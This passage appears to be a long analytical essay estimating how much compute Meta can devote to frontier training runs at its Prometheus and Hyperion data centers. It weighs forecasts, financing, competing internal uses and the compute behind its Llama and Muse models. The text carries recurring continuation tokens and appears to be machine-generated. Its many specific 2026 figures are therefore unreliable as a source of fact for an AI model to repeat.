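When Zuckerberg announced the clusters, he said SemiAnalysis had reported that Meta was on track to be the first lab with a supercluster of more than a gigawatt. Two other sites reached that size first. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts of IT power and the Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037. Prometheus has 676 megawatts even if every scheduled tent is running.

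Patel and colleagues also forecast that Hyperion would be the world's largest single campus by the end of 2027, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in its first phase. This could still happen, since Epoch AI's opening date is only one day later, but Hyperion seems more likely to open in stages that continue past 2027.

Epoch AI's forecast for Prometheus was also too high. In November 2025, Epoch expected the site to pass 1 gigawatt of total power in May 2026. The site had roughly half of that in May, largely because the gas plants meant to power the tents weren't ready. Putting the forecast into the formula would have given a training run about twice as large as Meta could actually have started that month.

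A year after the first SemiAnalysis article, Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Even counting only the well-known sites they assign to MSL, they found its training compute comparable to that of both companies through 2026 and 2027. If so, general estimates of what a leading lab can train should also apply to Meta, at least in terms of hardware.

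### Epoch AI's projections for the whole field

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected the size of the world's largest training runs from investment, the price and speed of chips, and the length of runs. In its median scenario, it assumed that the largest run would keep growing by a factor of 4.6 each year. The first model above 10^28 FLOP would appear in 2028 in that scenario, in 2027 in the aggressive one and in 2029 in the conservative one.

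Hyperion's middle estimate of 9.4 × 10^27 falls just short of 10^28. Meta could therefore keep up with the median scenario in 2028 if the site opened on time and Meta used nearly all of it to train one model. Prometheus could not reach 10^28 at any stage Epoch AI lists, even with 8-bit training at 35 percent utilisation, unless the run lasted about six months.

The conservative scenario, in which the cost of hardware for the largest run levels off at $30 billion by 2030, already looks doubtful. Epoch AI expects Hyperion's first phase to cost $61.8 billion, and by its typical split between computers and everything else, about $42 billion of that would go on hardware. A single run on most of the site would exceed the scenario's limit two years early.

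According to later figures from Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, a frontier run would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in mid-2026 and 1.3 × 10^28 in mid-2027. Prometheus could have come close to the 2026 figure only by training in 8 bits at 35 percent utilisation on every available chip, and it will fall well short of the 2027 figure. No training run this year is publicly known to have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

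Epoch AI wrote in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e if the trend held. With the utilisation and other values used here, that comes to 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP, less than half of what the growth rate gives for a few months earlier. The two estimates differ in how many useful operations each chip performs, and a longer run, or 8-bit training at higher utilisation, would close the gap. Prometheus is due to have only about 40 percent of the 2.5 million H100e by then, while Hyperion's first phase would have more than enough if it were open.

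In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, written for Epoch AI, Jaeho Lee (2025) estimated in December that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4, at 16-bit precision, in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. At about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP per run, Prometheus in August could have done about 58 in 100 days. Both figures count separate runs, which can train side by side in different buildings without exchanging data. A single run 58 times as large as GPT-4 would need the network and the quick recovery from failures that Meta is still working on.

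### Forum estimates for a gigawatt

Nesov's mid-2026 post gives the most explicit run sizes, which are for leading AI companies in general. It puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, trained on about 300 megawatts of chips. The figures rise to 6 × 10^27 FLOP on 1 gigawatt for 2027 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP on 3 gigawatts for 2028.

The 2027 figure is for almost exactly the amount of power that Prometheus will have when finished, yet it is 2.4 times the estimate above. The inputs account for the whole difference:

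| Input | Finished Prometheus | Nesov's gigawatt | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 2.3 × 10^21 per second | 2.0 × 10^21 | × 0.87 |
| Precision | Halved for 16-bit work | 8-bit | × 2 |
| Spare chips | 8 of every 72 | No deduction | × 1.13 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 40% | × 1.14 |
| Goodput | 85% | No separate deduction | × 1.18 |
| Length | 100 days | 3 months | × 0.9 |
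| Largest run | 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 6 × 10^27 | × 2.4 |

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from precision. Without the halving for precision, they would differ by less than 20 percent. Nesov infers 8-bit training from the design of Rubin, reasoning that Nvidia would not have favoured 8-bit speed so heavily unless its customers meant to train with it. That is a good argument for 2027 and later, but it is weaker evidence of how busy a chip stays at that precision. Utilisation of 40 percent is in the upper part of the range that Epoch AI's two readings would allow for 8-bit work. The true ceiling for a gigawatt of Blackwell chips is probably between the two estimates.

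An earlier post, Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), estimated that OpenAI's Abilene site would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026 and could pretrain a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP at 16-bit precision. This is consistent with a run of about 105 days at 40 percent utilisation. The estimate is about 1.5 times the one for the finished Prometheus. Both assume 16-bit precision, and the gap is explained by the Abilene estimate's higher utilisation and lack of deductions for spares and failures.

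The hardware part of that forecast was close. Epoch AI now lists Abilene at 1,019,000 H100e, or about 400,000 Blackwell chips, which is within 10 percent of the speed Nesov expected.

Estimates of how companies would use such hardware have fared worse. Nesov thought Anthropic's Mythos 5 had probably used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Mythos and a model known as Spud were the first models big enough to use 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes both guesses about Mythos less likely, although Mythos could be an exception.

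### Older and larger estimates

Some published estimates for sites of this size are much higher. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The finished Prometheus, at about 1 gigawatt, would support a run a quarter the size of the lower figure, and 5 gigawatts of Rubin chips at Hyperion would support one about a tenth the size of the higher figure.

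The study made projections for 2030, so it could assume more efficient chips than the ones Meta is installing, and it allowed for runs of up to nine months. Its estimate based on chip supply shows how much the length of a run matters. In that estimate, 100 million H100e support a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, four times as much per H100e as in the estimates here. Nine months of 16-bit training at 40 percent utilisation, with no deduction for failures or spares, would produce about that amount.

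Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, more than 20 times the middle estimate for Hyperion. This assumes that the US government pools private companies' computing resources and that investment reaches the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak. The figure is an upper limit for a country rather than a forecast for any one company's site.

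### Whether there is enough text for the largest runs

A company with enough chips might still lack enough training data. Nesov assumes that about 200 trillion tokens of distinct pretraining data exist. A token is a short piece of text or its equivalent in images or sound. Nesov also assumes that a model with an eighth of its parameters active at any time makes the best use of compute when trained on about 120 tokens per active parameter.

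Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so these assumptions determine how much data a run of any size needs. A run at Prometheus's August limit of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP would need about 155 trillion tokens, which is within the supply. A run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP would use the entire supply, and Prometheus should be able to support a larger run than that during 2027. A run at Hyperion's middle estimate would need more than 430 trillion tokens, over twice the supply.

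A company can train past that point by repeating data and making the model larger than would otherwise be ideal. Nesov expects the companies to do both, but each extra FLOP then improves the model by less. The total amount of usable data is a guess, and a few hundred trillion tokens of good synthetic text would raise the limit. Meta could also use the surplus compute for RL, which depends on a supply of tasks instead of text.

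## Working out how much of Meta's spending and computing goes to frontier training

A single frontier training run probably gets between an eighth and a little under half of Prometheus's computing power, averaged over 100 days. Meta's spending is a poor guide to that share, because the company buys far more computing power than Prometheus holds and has many other uses for it.

### What Meta spends

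Meta's capital expenditure, its spending on lasting assets such as buildings, chips and network equipment, was $72.2 billion in 2025. That was slightly above the $70–72 billion it had forecast that October, and equal to 36 percent of the $201 billion in revenue that Meta (2026) reported for the year.

Meta expects to spend nearly twice as much in 2026. In July it forecast $130–145 billion, and in October it raised the lower end to $135 billion (Meta, 2026). Third-quarter spending was $34.9 billion, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, fell to minus $2.1 billion. 杨, in *Meta大涨！Q3营收超预期，上调AI资本开支，拟发行无投票权新股*, describes this as the first negative figure since Meta went public. Meta also plans a new class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money for AI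 without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

The best evidence about 2027 comes from contracts Meta has already signed. *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that Meta's 22 October filing lists about $825 billion in future commitments, up from about $700 billion in July. Leases that have not yet started, on data centers and energy facilities, account for $355.7 billion. Another $454.5 billion is in purchase contracts that Meta generally can't cancel, for cloud computing, electricity and hardware such as smart glasses. About $121.4 billion falls due in 2027, up from $81.7 billion in the filing three months earlier.

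That is consistent with SemiAnalysis's expectation that Meta's 2027 capital expenditure will be "shockingly high". It is not itself a forecast of capital expenditure, because it includes cloud rental, which is a running cost, and some of the money pays for consumer devices.

Prometheus accounts for a small part of Meta's spending in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a complete AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, the 308 megawatts scheduled to start at Prometheus between January and the end of November 2026 would cost about $11.7 billion, or 8 percent of the midpoint of Meta's spending forecast for the year. The comparison is rough because Meta pays for much of a building before it opens. Even so, most of the money must be going to other sites, including Hyperion,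 and to ordinary servers.

### Who pays for Hyperion's buildings

In October 2025 Meta moved the Hyperion campus into a joint venture, which Fortune (2026) described as financial groundwork for a much larger site than Meta first planned. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta owns 20 percent. The venture's budget is about $27 billion, which covers the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling debt to the bond manager Pimco and other investors. Meta contributed the land and the partly built structures, and received about $3 billion in cash.

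Meta will rent the finished campus from the venture under four-year leases that it can extend. Opponents of the gas plants have pointed out that Meta can therefore leave after four years. But if it leaves during the first 16 years, it may have to compensate the venture for a fall in the campus's value, up to a cap.

Meta covers any loss in the buildings' value up to the cap, and Blue Owl's funds and their lenders bear losses beyond the cap or after the 16 years. Meta carries all the risk on the chips, which are outside the venture and lose value much faster than buildings.

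The arrangement also makes capital expenditure a worse measure of what Meta is building. Meta will record most of the cost of Hyperion's buildings as rent, spread over many years. Similarly, Vantage and QTS own some of the halls at Prometheus, and Williams owns the gas plants. These companies pay for construction, while Meta commits to years of payments. The Next Web reports that Meta was also raising $13 billion in outside money for a data center in El Paso, Texas.

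Larry McDonald, a Wall Street strategist cited by 金融界, puts Meta's off-balance-sheet financing at about $600 billion, up from $35 billion. By his figure, most of what Meta has promised to pay is not included in its long-term debt, which was about $81 billion at the end of September.

### Does Hyperion's $50 billion include the chips?

Two figures for Hyperion seem to contradict each other. Epoch AI estimates $61.8 billion for a first phase of about 1.6 gigawatts, while Meta has announced "more than $50 billion" for 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's cost model shows what each sum could buy:

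| | First phase, 1.6 GW | Full campus, 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and utility works | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| Servers and network | $42 billion | $130 billion |
| Total | $62 billion | $190 billion |

Fifty billion dollars would not quite pay for the buildings of a 5-gigawatt campus, and would pay for only about 1.3 gigawatts with chips included. Meta's $50 billion figure therefore almost certainly excludes most or all of the chips, unless it covers only part of the campus.

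Both may be true, judging by the joint venture's budget of $27 billion for the original campus without servers, or about $16.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, the buildings for 5 gigawatts would cost about $83 billion, so "more than $50 billion" looks like a minimum for what Meta has committed so far. The Next Web has used a figure of $200 billion for Hyperion, which is close to what the whole campus would cost with its chips.

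### Ranking, advertisements and Muse

Meta's oldest use for AI chips is in recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements each person sees. In its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta said it had doubled the number of GPUs that train GEM, its main model for ranking advertisements, during that quarter, but it did not give the number.

SemiAnalysis believes Meta thinks it can make these advertising models more than ten times as complex, which would take more chips to train and run them. The return comes quickly and is easy to measure. With revenue at $64.6 billion a quarter, a 1 percent gain is worth about $2.6 billion a year. The return on a frontier model is less certain, so recommendation is probably MSL's toughest internal competitor for computing. Much of the recommendation work can run in Meta's other data centers, though, so it may take little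 capacity from Prometheus.

Meta told investors on the January call that its video generation tools for advertisers had reached a revenue rate of $10 billion a year, but it has not disclosed how many chips the tools use. Generating video takes a lot of computing, and the amount will probably increase as the tools grow.

Muse, the AI assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, could become a far larger user of computing. 杨 cites more than 10 million downloads by the October results, and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. An assistant that browses websites and carries out errands processes far more text than a chatbot answering one question.

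The chips this takes can only be guessed at, but a simple calculation gives the scale. Suppose that 10 million people each use a million tokens a day, and that the model has 100 billion active parameters. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Suppose also that the chips reach 10 percent of their peak speed, since memory holds them back when a model is writing:

10^7 people × 10^6 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP = 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day

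1.979 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds × 10% ≈ 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP a day per H100e

2 × 10^24 ÷ 1.7 × 10^19 ≈ 117,000 H100e

That would be 15 percent of the capacity scheduled for Prometheus at the end of November. Meta's apps have 3.64 billion daily users, and if a tenth of them used Muse this heavily, the assistant would need about 4.3 million H100e, slightly more than the whole first phase of Hyperion. Meta can greatly reduce that requirement by sending easy requests to smaller models. But if Muse succeeded, Meta would have less computing left for training unless it kept adding chips.

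### Experiments and practice tasks

Researchers test ideas on smaller models before committing to a large run, and train some models that never reach the public. Meta has not disclosed how much compute this takes. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than to the final runs of released models. MSL, a newer lab that has had to rebuild its methods, may well need a larger share for experiments than OpenAI did.

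Reinforcement learning (RL) also takes computing to test tasks before they are used in a training run. Kan and colleagues report that about 3,000 Meta engineers now make RL tasks full-time. A useful task has to be hard enough that the model often fails and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds, and the only way to check this is to have a model attempt it many times. Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, expects an engineer to finish one good task a week. If Meta's engineers work at that pace, the lab has about 3,000 new tasks to test every week.

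### Selling computing to others

According to Epoch AI, Meta is the only one of the five largest American data center companies without a major cloud business, though that may change. Zuckerberg said in May that Meta could sell compute if it felt it had overbuilt, according to the newsletter ARPU. Bloomberg reported around the start of July that Meta was building such a business, and Meta's shares jumped more than 7 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg then confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea and said it "makes sense" (The Next Web's *Zuckerberg confirms Meta is eyeing an AI cloud business* (2026)). When investors pressed him for details at the end of the month, he gave no concrete plan, according to 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026).

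SemiAnalysis expects Meta to copy the business model of SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic and Google at three to four times the usual price per megawatt in exchange for letting either side cancel with 90 days' notice. At those prices, a gigawatt earns about $50 billion a year, and 200 megawatts would bring in $10 billion.

At these prices, a training run could cost Meta several times as much in lost rental income as in wear on its hardware. A run using a quarter of Prometheus at its scheduled November size would take up 169 megawatts and about $4.4 billion worth of servers and network equipment. If that equipment lasts five years, 100 days of training uses up about $240 million of its value. Renting out the same chips for those 100 days would earn about $2.3 billion at SpaceX's prices, or about $600–800 million at ordinary cloud prices.

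The 90-day notice period matters as much as the price because it is nearly as long as a training run. Meta could take chips back for its next model but not for one already in progress. Kan and colleagues say that a long-term sale with no right to reclaim the chips would suggest to them that Meta's resolve had seriously weakened.

SemiAnalysis also believed in July that Meta was in final talks to run private copies of Anthropic's Claude for its own staff. If Meta hosted these copies itself, they would use some of its chips too.

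### Would Meta have more compute than OpenAI or Anthropic?

Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would pass both OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, but warned that a meaningful part of Meta's AI compute would go to recommendation and generated advertisements. Their narrower claim, that MSL's training compute is comparable to each rival's, is based only on high-profile sites.

The broad claim is plausible. At Epoch AI's rates, $140 billion would buy 3.7 gigawatts of complete AI data centers, more than five times the power scheduled for Prometheus in November, and Meta also rents cloud computing. But the claim is about the whole company, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* cautions that a lab may not have access to much of the compute its parent owns. It gives Google as the example, and Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under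 half of Google's total. If MSL's share of Meta's compute were similar, Meta could own more AI compute than OpenAI and MSL could still have less to use than OpenAI does.

SemiAnalysis breaks down Meta's compute by quarter into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), other AI and everything else, but only paying subscribers can see the numbers. Its public charts don't show which sites it assigns to MSL, how much of each site it counts as running, or how it separates training from serving.

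Epoch AI's site estimates allow a partial check of the narrower claim. Prometheus was due to have 770,000 H100e at the end of November. Three buildings in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which Epoch AI tentatively links to Meta, would add about 500,000 if they opened on schedule, bringing the total to nearly 1.3 million. OpenAI has 1,019,000 at Abilene alone, and it rents from several other providers. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. An even split would have given each up to 1.3 million, about as much as the two sites would have a year later.

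The sites that outsiders can see don't give MSL as much total compute as its rivals at the end of 2026. MSL could still match them on training compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic have to use a large part of their chips to serve paying customers, while Muse was only two months old in November. It could also match them if it rents a lot of capacity, or if SemiAnalysis is right that Prometheus is much larger than Epoch AI estimates.

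A company-wide projection made in July could also be wrong about timing, by counting capacity at several sites before it has power. Epoch AI's mid-2026 ranking of the largest sites gave Prometheus 760,000 H100e in late May, but Epoch's current timeline gives 419,000 for that month, probably because the earlier figure included tents that had no power yet.

Two weeks after SemiAnalysis published its favourable forecast, its article *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) described a bloated infrastructure group whose cultural problems had led to expensive mistakes, including the acquisition of the chip company Rivos. If this is right, Meta gets less usable computing for its money than a comparison of budgets would suggest.

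### Investors' doubts and Meta's answer

Meta's shares fell sharply in October 2025 after it signalled even heavier spending for 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as replying, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting". Investors worry that Meta has to find a use for nearly all of its own chips, whereas Microsoft, Google and Amazon can rent out those they don't need.

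Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that the company would have the capacity ready if superintelligence comes early. If it takes longer, he said, the spare compute could speed up the main business, which could profitably use much more than it was getting. In the worst case, Meta would slow new construction until it needed the capacity it had already built.

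ARPU's newsletter doubts the middle part of that answer, arguing that a better Instagram advertisement needs only so much computing. Results since then have so far favoured Meta. In the third quarter of 2026 it showed 10 percent more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14 percent more for each, and SemiAnalysis attributes much of the company's faster growth to its GPUs. That doesn't prove that the next few gigawatts would pay as well as the earlier ones. Gerut reports that in October investors still wanted clarity about how the spending would produce returns.

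The easier it is for Meta to move chips to advertising or outside customers, the safer the investment is for shareholders, but the less certain it is that those chips will train a frontier model. If a Muse model disappointed or cash became tight, Meta could cut MSL's share of the chips without closing any buildings.

### The share left for one run

No one outside Meta knows what share of Prometheus one model gets, so the range below is an inference, built from two separate guesses.

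The first is the share of the site left after recommendation, advertisements, Muse users and any outside customers. A reasonable range is 60 to 90 percent. This share is probably higher than for Meta's chips as a whole, because Meta announced Prometheus as MSL's cluster, SemiAnalysis says most new capacity goes to the lab, and the tents have too little backup power to suit a product that must never go down.

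The second guess is how much of the remainder goes to one flagship model, including its RL, rather than to experiments, task testing and smaller models. A range of 20 to 50 percent seems reasonable. Nesov assumes 15 to 33 percent of all compute for leading companies, but that covers only pretraining, so the figure should be somewhat higher with RL included. A lab that is trying to catch up also has reason to concentrate on one model.

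Low: 60% × 20% = 12%

Middle: 75% × 33% ≈ 25%

High: 90% × 50% = 45%

The job sizes that Meta's engineers have published fall near the two ends of the range. A 32,000-GPU job would use about 17 percent of the roughly 190,000 chips, excluding spares, that Prometheus could have had running in August, and the 98,000-GPU test would use about 52 percent.

Applied to the ceilings for a 100-day run, the shares give:

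| | Ceiling | 12% | 25% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, August 2026 | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 |
| Prometheus, November 2026 (scheduled) | 1.7 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 7.7 × 10^26 |
| Hyperion, first phase | 9.4 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 4.2 × 10^27 |

Even the lowest estimate is above California's threshold. The middle estimate for Prometheus in November is a little below Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so with an ordinary split of the site's computing, Meta's training run would be about as large as the one xAI completed in 2025.

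Meta could go well above 45 percent for a few weeks by pausing experiments, and a company in a race might do so near the end of an important run. Sustaining that share for 100 days would be harder, because researchers need those chips to prepare the next model. The range is less reliable for Hyperion, where the lower half is more likely because conventional halls will suit Muse better than tents do and the assistant may have many more users by 2028.

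## Checking the estimates against the models Meta has trained

The largest Llama run whose compute outsiders can calculate used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4 percent of what Prometheus could have done in 100 days at its August 2026 size. Muse Wonder, which Meta trained at Prometheus and released in October, probably used more, but Meta hasn't published the amount. Muse Wonder scored within two points of the top model on a widely used index. A shortage of chips for the final run is therefore probably not keeping Meta from the lead.

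### The Llama models

When a company publishes a model's size and the amount of data it learned from, the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives the pretraining compute:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The model's prediction takes about 2 of those 6 FLOP, and working out the adjustments takes the other 4. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 15.6 trillion training tokens:

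6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The paper reports the same total. The calculation for the Llama 4 models needs a little more care because they are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, but only 17 billion are active for each token. Behemoth has nearly 2 trillion, with 288 billion active. Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025 while still training it, and has not released it.

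| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute | Time on Prometheus, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 days |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | About 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4.4 hours |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | About 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 | 4.3 days |

The Behemoth row assumes that the model was trained on the whole Llama 4 data mixture, which Meta put at more than 30 trillion tokens. Maverick's figure leaves out some of the compute needed to produce it, because Meta trained Maverick partly to match Behemoth's predictions. Building Maverick from scratch would therefore also require training a model like Behemoth.

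The Llama runs also test the formula behind the Prometheus estimates, which assumes that working chips deliver about 30 percent of their 16-bit peak after allowing for failures. Meta counted 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, or about 80 days on 16,000 GPUs. (The 54 days for which it logged interruptions covered only part of the run.) Dividing the compute by the GPU time gives the average speed:

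3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (3.084 × 10^7 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per GPU

That is 35 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak. Meta trained Behemoth with 8-bit numbers and reported 390 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 20 percent of the 8-bit peak. The formula assumes 17.5 percent. If the newer racks at Prometheus run as efficiently as the H100s did, the site's limits are about 15 percent higher than the earlier estimates. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much of the site one run would use.

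### What "ten times less compute" means

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. The month before, The New York Times had reported that Meta had postponed a model code-named Avocado because it fell short of rivals' models in internal tests. In its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark*, Meta claimed that its new recipe (the combination of model design, training method and data) could reach the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

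Meta supported the claim with a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's performance to the compute used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models with the same recipe, increasing the compute each time, and fit a curve to the results. For loss, the error that remains after pretraining, a common form is:

Loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants that the researchers adjust to fit the curve to their results. They can then extend the curve to find how much compute the recipe would need to match an older model, and compare that with the amount the older model used.

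Small improvements in loss can save a lot of compute. If α is 0.15, ten times as much compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71. A new recipe that lowers the removable loss by 29 percent at every size therefore has the same effect as using ten times the compute with the old one.

Maverick took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so if Meta's claim is right, a model as good as Maverick would now take less than 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 27 minutes on all of Prometheus. But Muse Spark is a much better model than Maverick, and the ratio can't be used to estimate how much compute the improvement took.

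Even the ratio requires caution, because Meta measured it on small models, and an advantage at small scale can shrink as runs grow. Maverick was also an easy model to beat, so part of the tenfold gain probably comes from methods other labs already had.

The early results are consistent with that interpretation. Kan and colleagues found that Muse Spark lagged DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese open-weight models released at about the same time, on most benchmarks. They noted that this was arguably a step back for Meta, since Llama 3.1 405B had been the best open model when it was released.

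### How much compute Muse Spark could have taken

Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published on 15 October, gives a better way to estimate the compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, which dates from August, rather than the original model from April.

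The announcement doesn't give the number of training tokens, but by the 6-times rule, each trillion tokens would require about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Training tokens | Why this number | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 22 trillion | The same as Maverick | 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40 trillion | Enough to reach the EU threshold | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 200 trillion | All the distinct data that Nesov assumes exists | 5.0 × 10^25 |
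| 400 trillion | Enough to reach California's threshold | 1.0 × 10^26 |

Meta would have had to train this model on all the world's usable pretraining data twice to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is very unlikely for a model of its size. A figure between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP is much more plausible. Prometheus could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a little over four days.

The range covers only pretraining compute. Meta hasn't said how much compute it used for RL. If RL used as much as pretraining, even the 200-trillion-token case would only just reach California's threshold. The range also excludes the compute used to train any larger model that may have served as a teacher, as Behemoth did for Maverick.

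### What Meta has disclosed about Muse Wonder

Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full followed on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that the company trained both at Prometheus and built them on "larger, stronger base models" than the Spark series. Lee and colleagues reported the run's goodput, but Meta has not given the number of parameters, tokens or chips, or the length of the run. Any two or three of these figures would be enough for an estimate.

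Prices offer a weak clue to the size. A Korean analysis of the release, PyTorchKR's *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), compares what Meta charges developers for its models. Muse Wonder costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output, against $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.3. If Spark 1.3 has the same 42 billion active parameters as the open version, and if prices rise in step with active parameters, Muse Wonder has:

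42 billion × 3.2 ≈ 134 billion active parameters, going by the input price

42 billion × 4.7 ≈ 198 billion, going by the output price

Pretraining would have taken 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for a model of the lower size trained on 30 trillion tokens, and 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP for one of the higher size trained on 200 trillion. Meta may charge more for its best model simply because customers will pay it, in which case the model is smaller than estimated here.

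Muse Wonder's training compute can also be estimated from the site's capacity. Epoch AI counted 419,000 H100e at Prometheus from January until the first tents started in August, a period that includes the months when Meta probably did most of the training. A 100-day run on every working chip would have used about 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If Muse Wonder got 12 to 45 percent of the site, the range estimated for a typical flagship model, its training used 1.1 to 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

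The two ranges overlap from about 1.1 to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Neither is strong evidence, but because they share no inputs, the overlap is mildly reassuring. Muse Wonder probably took on the order of 10^26 FLOP to train, several times more than Behemoth and several times less than the site's limit, though it could have taken as little as Llama 3.1. Muse Wonder Full's training compute is harder to estimate. Developers can't buy the model by the token, and the highest reasoning setting on Muse Wonder does not select it, so it may be a larger model or the same one using more computing for each answer.

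### How good Muse Wonder is

Muse Wonder Full scored 56 at launch on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests that an independent benchmarking firm runs itself. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that this tied Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. This was a large improvement for a lab whose first model had trailed free Chinese models six months earlier.

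The individual tests were more mixed. By PyTorchKR's count, the two Wonder models came first in 7 of the 14 comparisons that Meta published, and Opus 5.5 in 6. These are some of the results that Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, took from Meta's model card:

| Test | Task | Muse Wonder Full | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | Long software projects | 57.5% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46.3% |
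| Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work from source documents | 13.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 8.6% |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding a whole program from scratch | 59% | Claude Opus 5.5, 70.5% |

Muse Wonder Full also had the highest score on DeepSWE, another test of long coding tasks, at 79 percent. It scored lower than Opus 5.5 on HealthBench Pro, a medical test, and on a test of operating a computer through its screen.

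Meta ran many of the competing models itself and describes those runs as best-effort, so its engineers may not have found the prompts and tools that suit each model. The SWE-Marathon comparison is even looser, because the scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came from the official public leaderboard, where the models ran in their makers' own coding tools. Muse Wonder Full leads that leaderboard with 53.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 is second with 51.3, a gap of 1.8 points instead of 11.

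Meta's large lead on a memory test, where it scored 85.6, deserves less weight because Meta designed the test. Most of the winning scores belong to Muse Wonder Full, which is available only to subscribers who pay $50 a month or more for Meta's coding product. The basic Muse Wonder, which any developer can use, beats all three rivals in only 4 of the 14 comparisons.

### Where the frontier had moved by November

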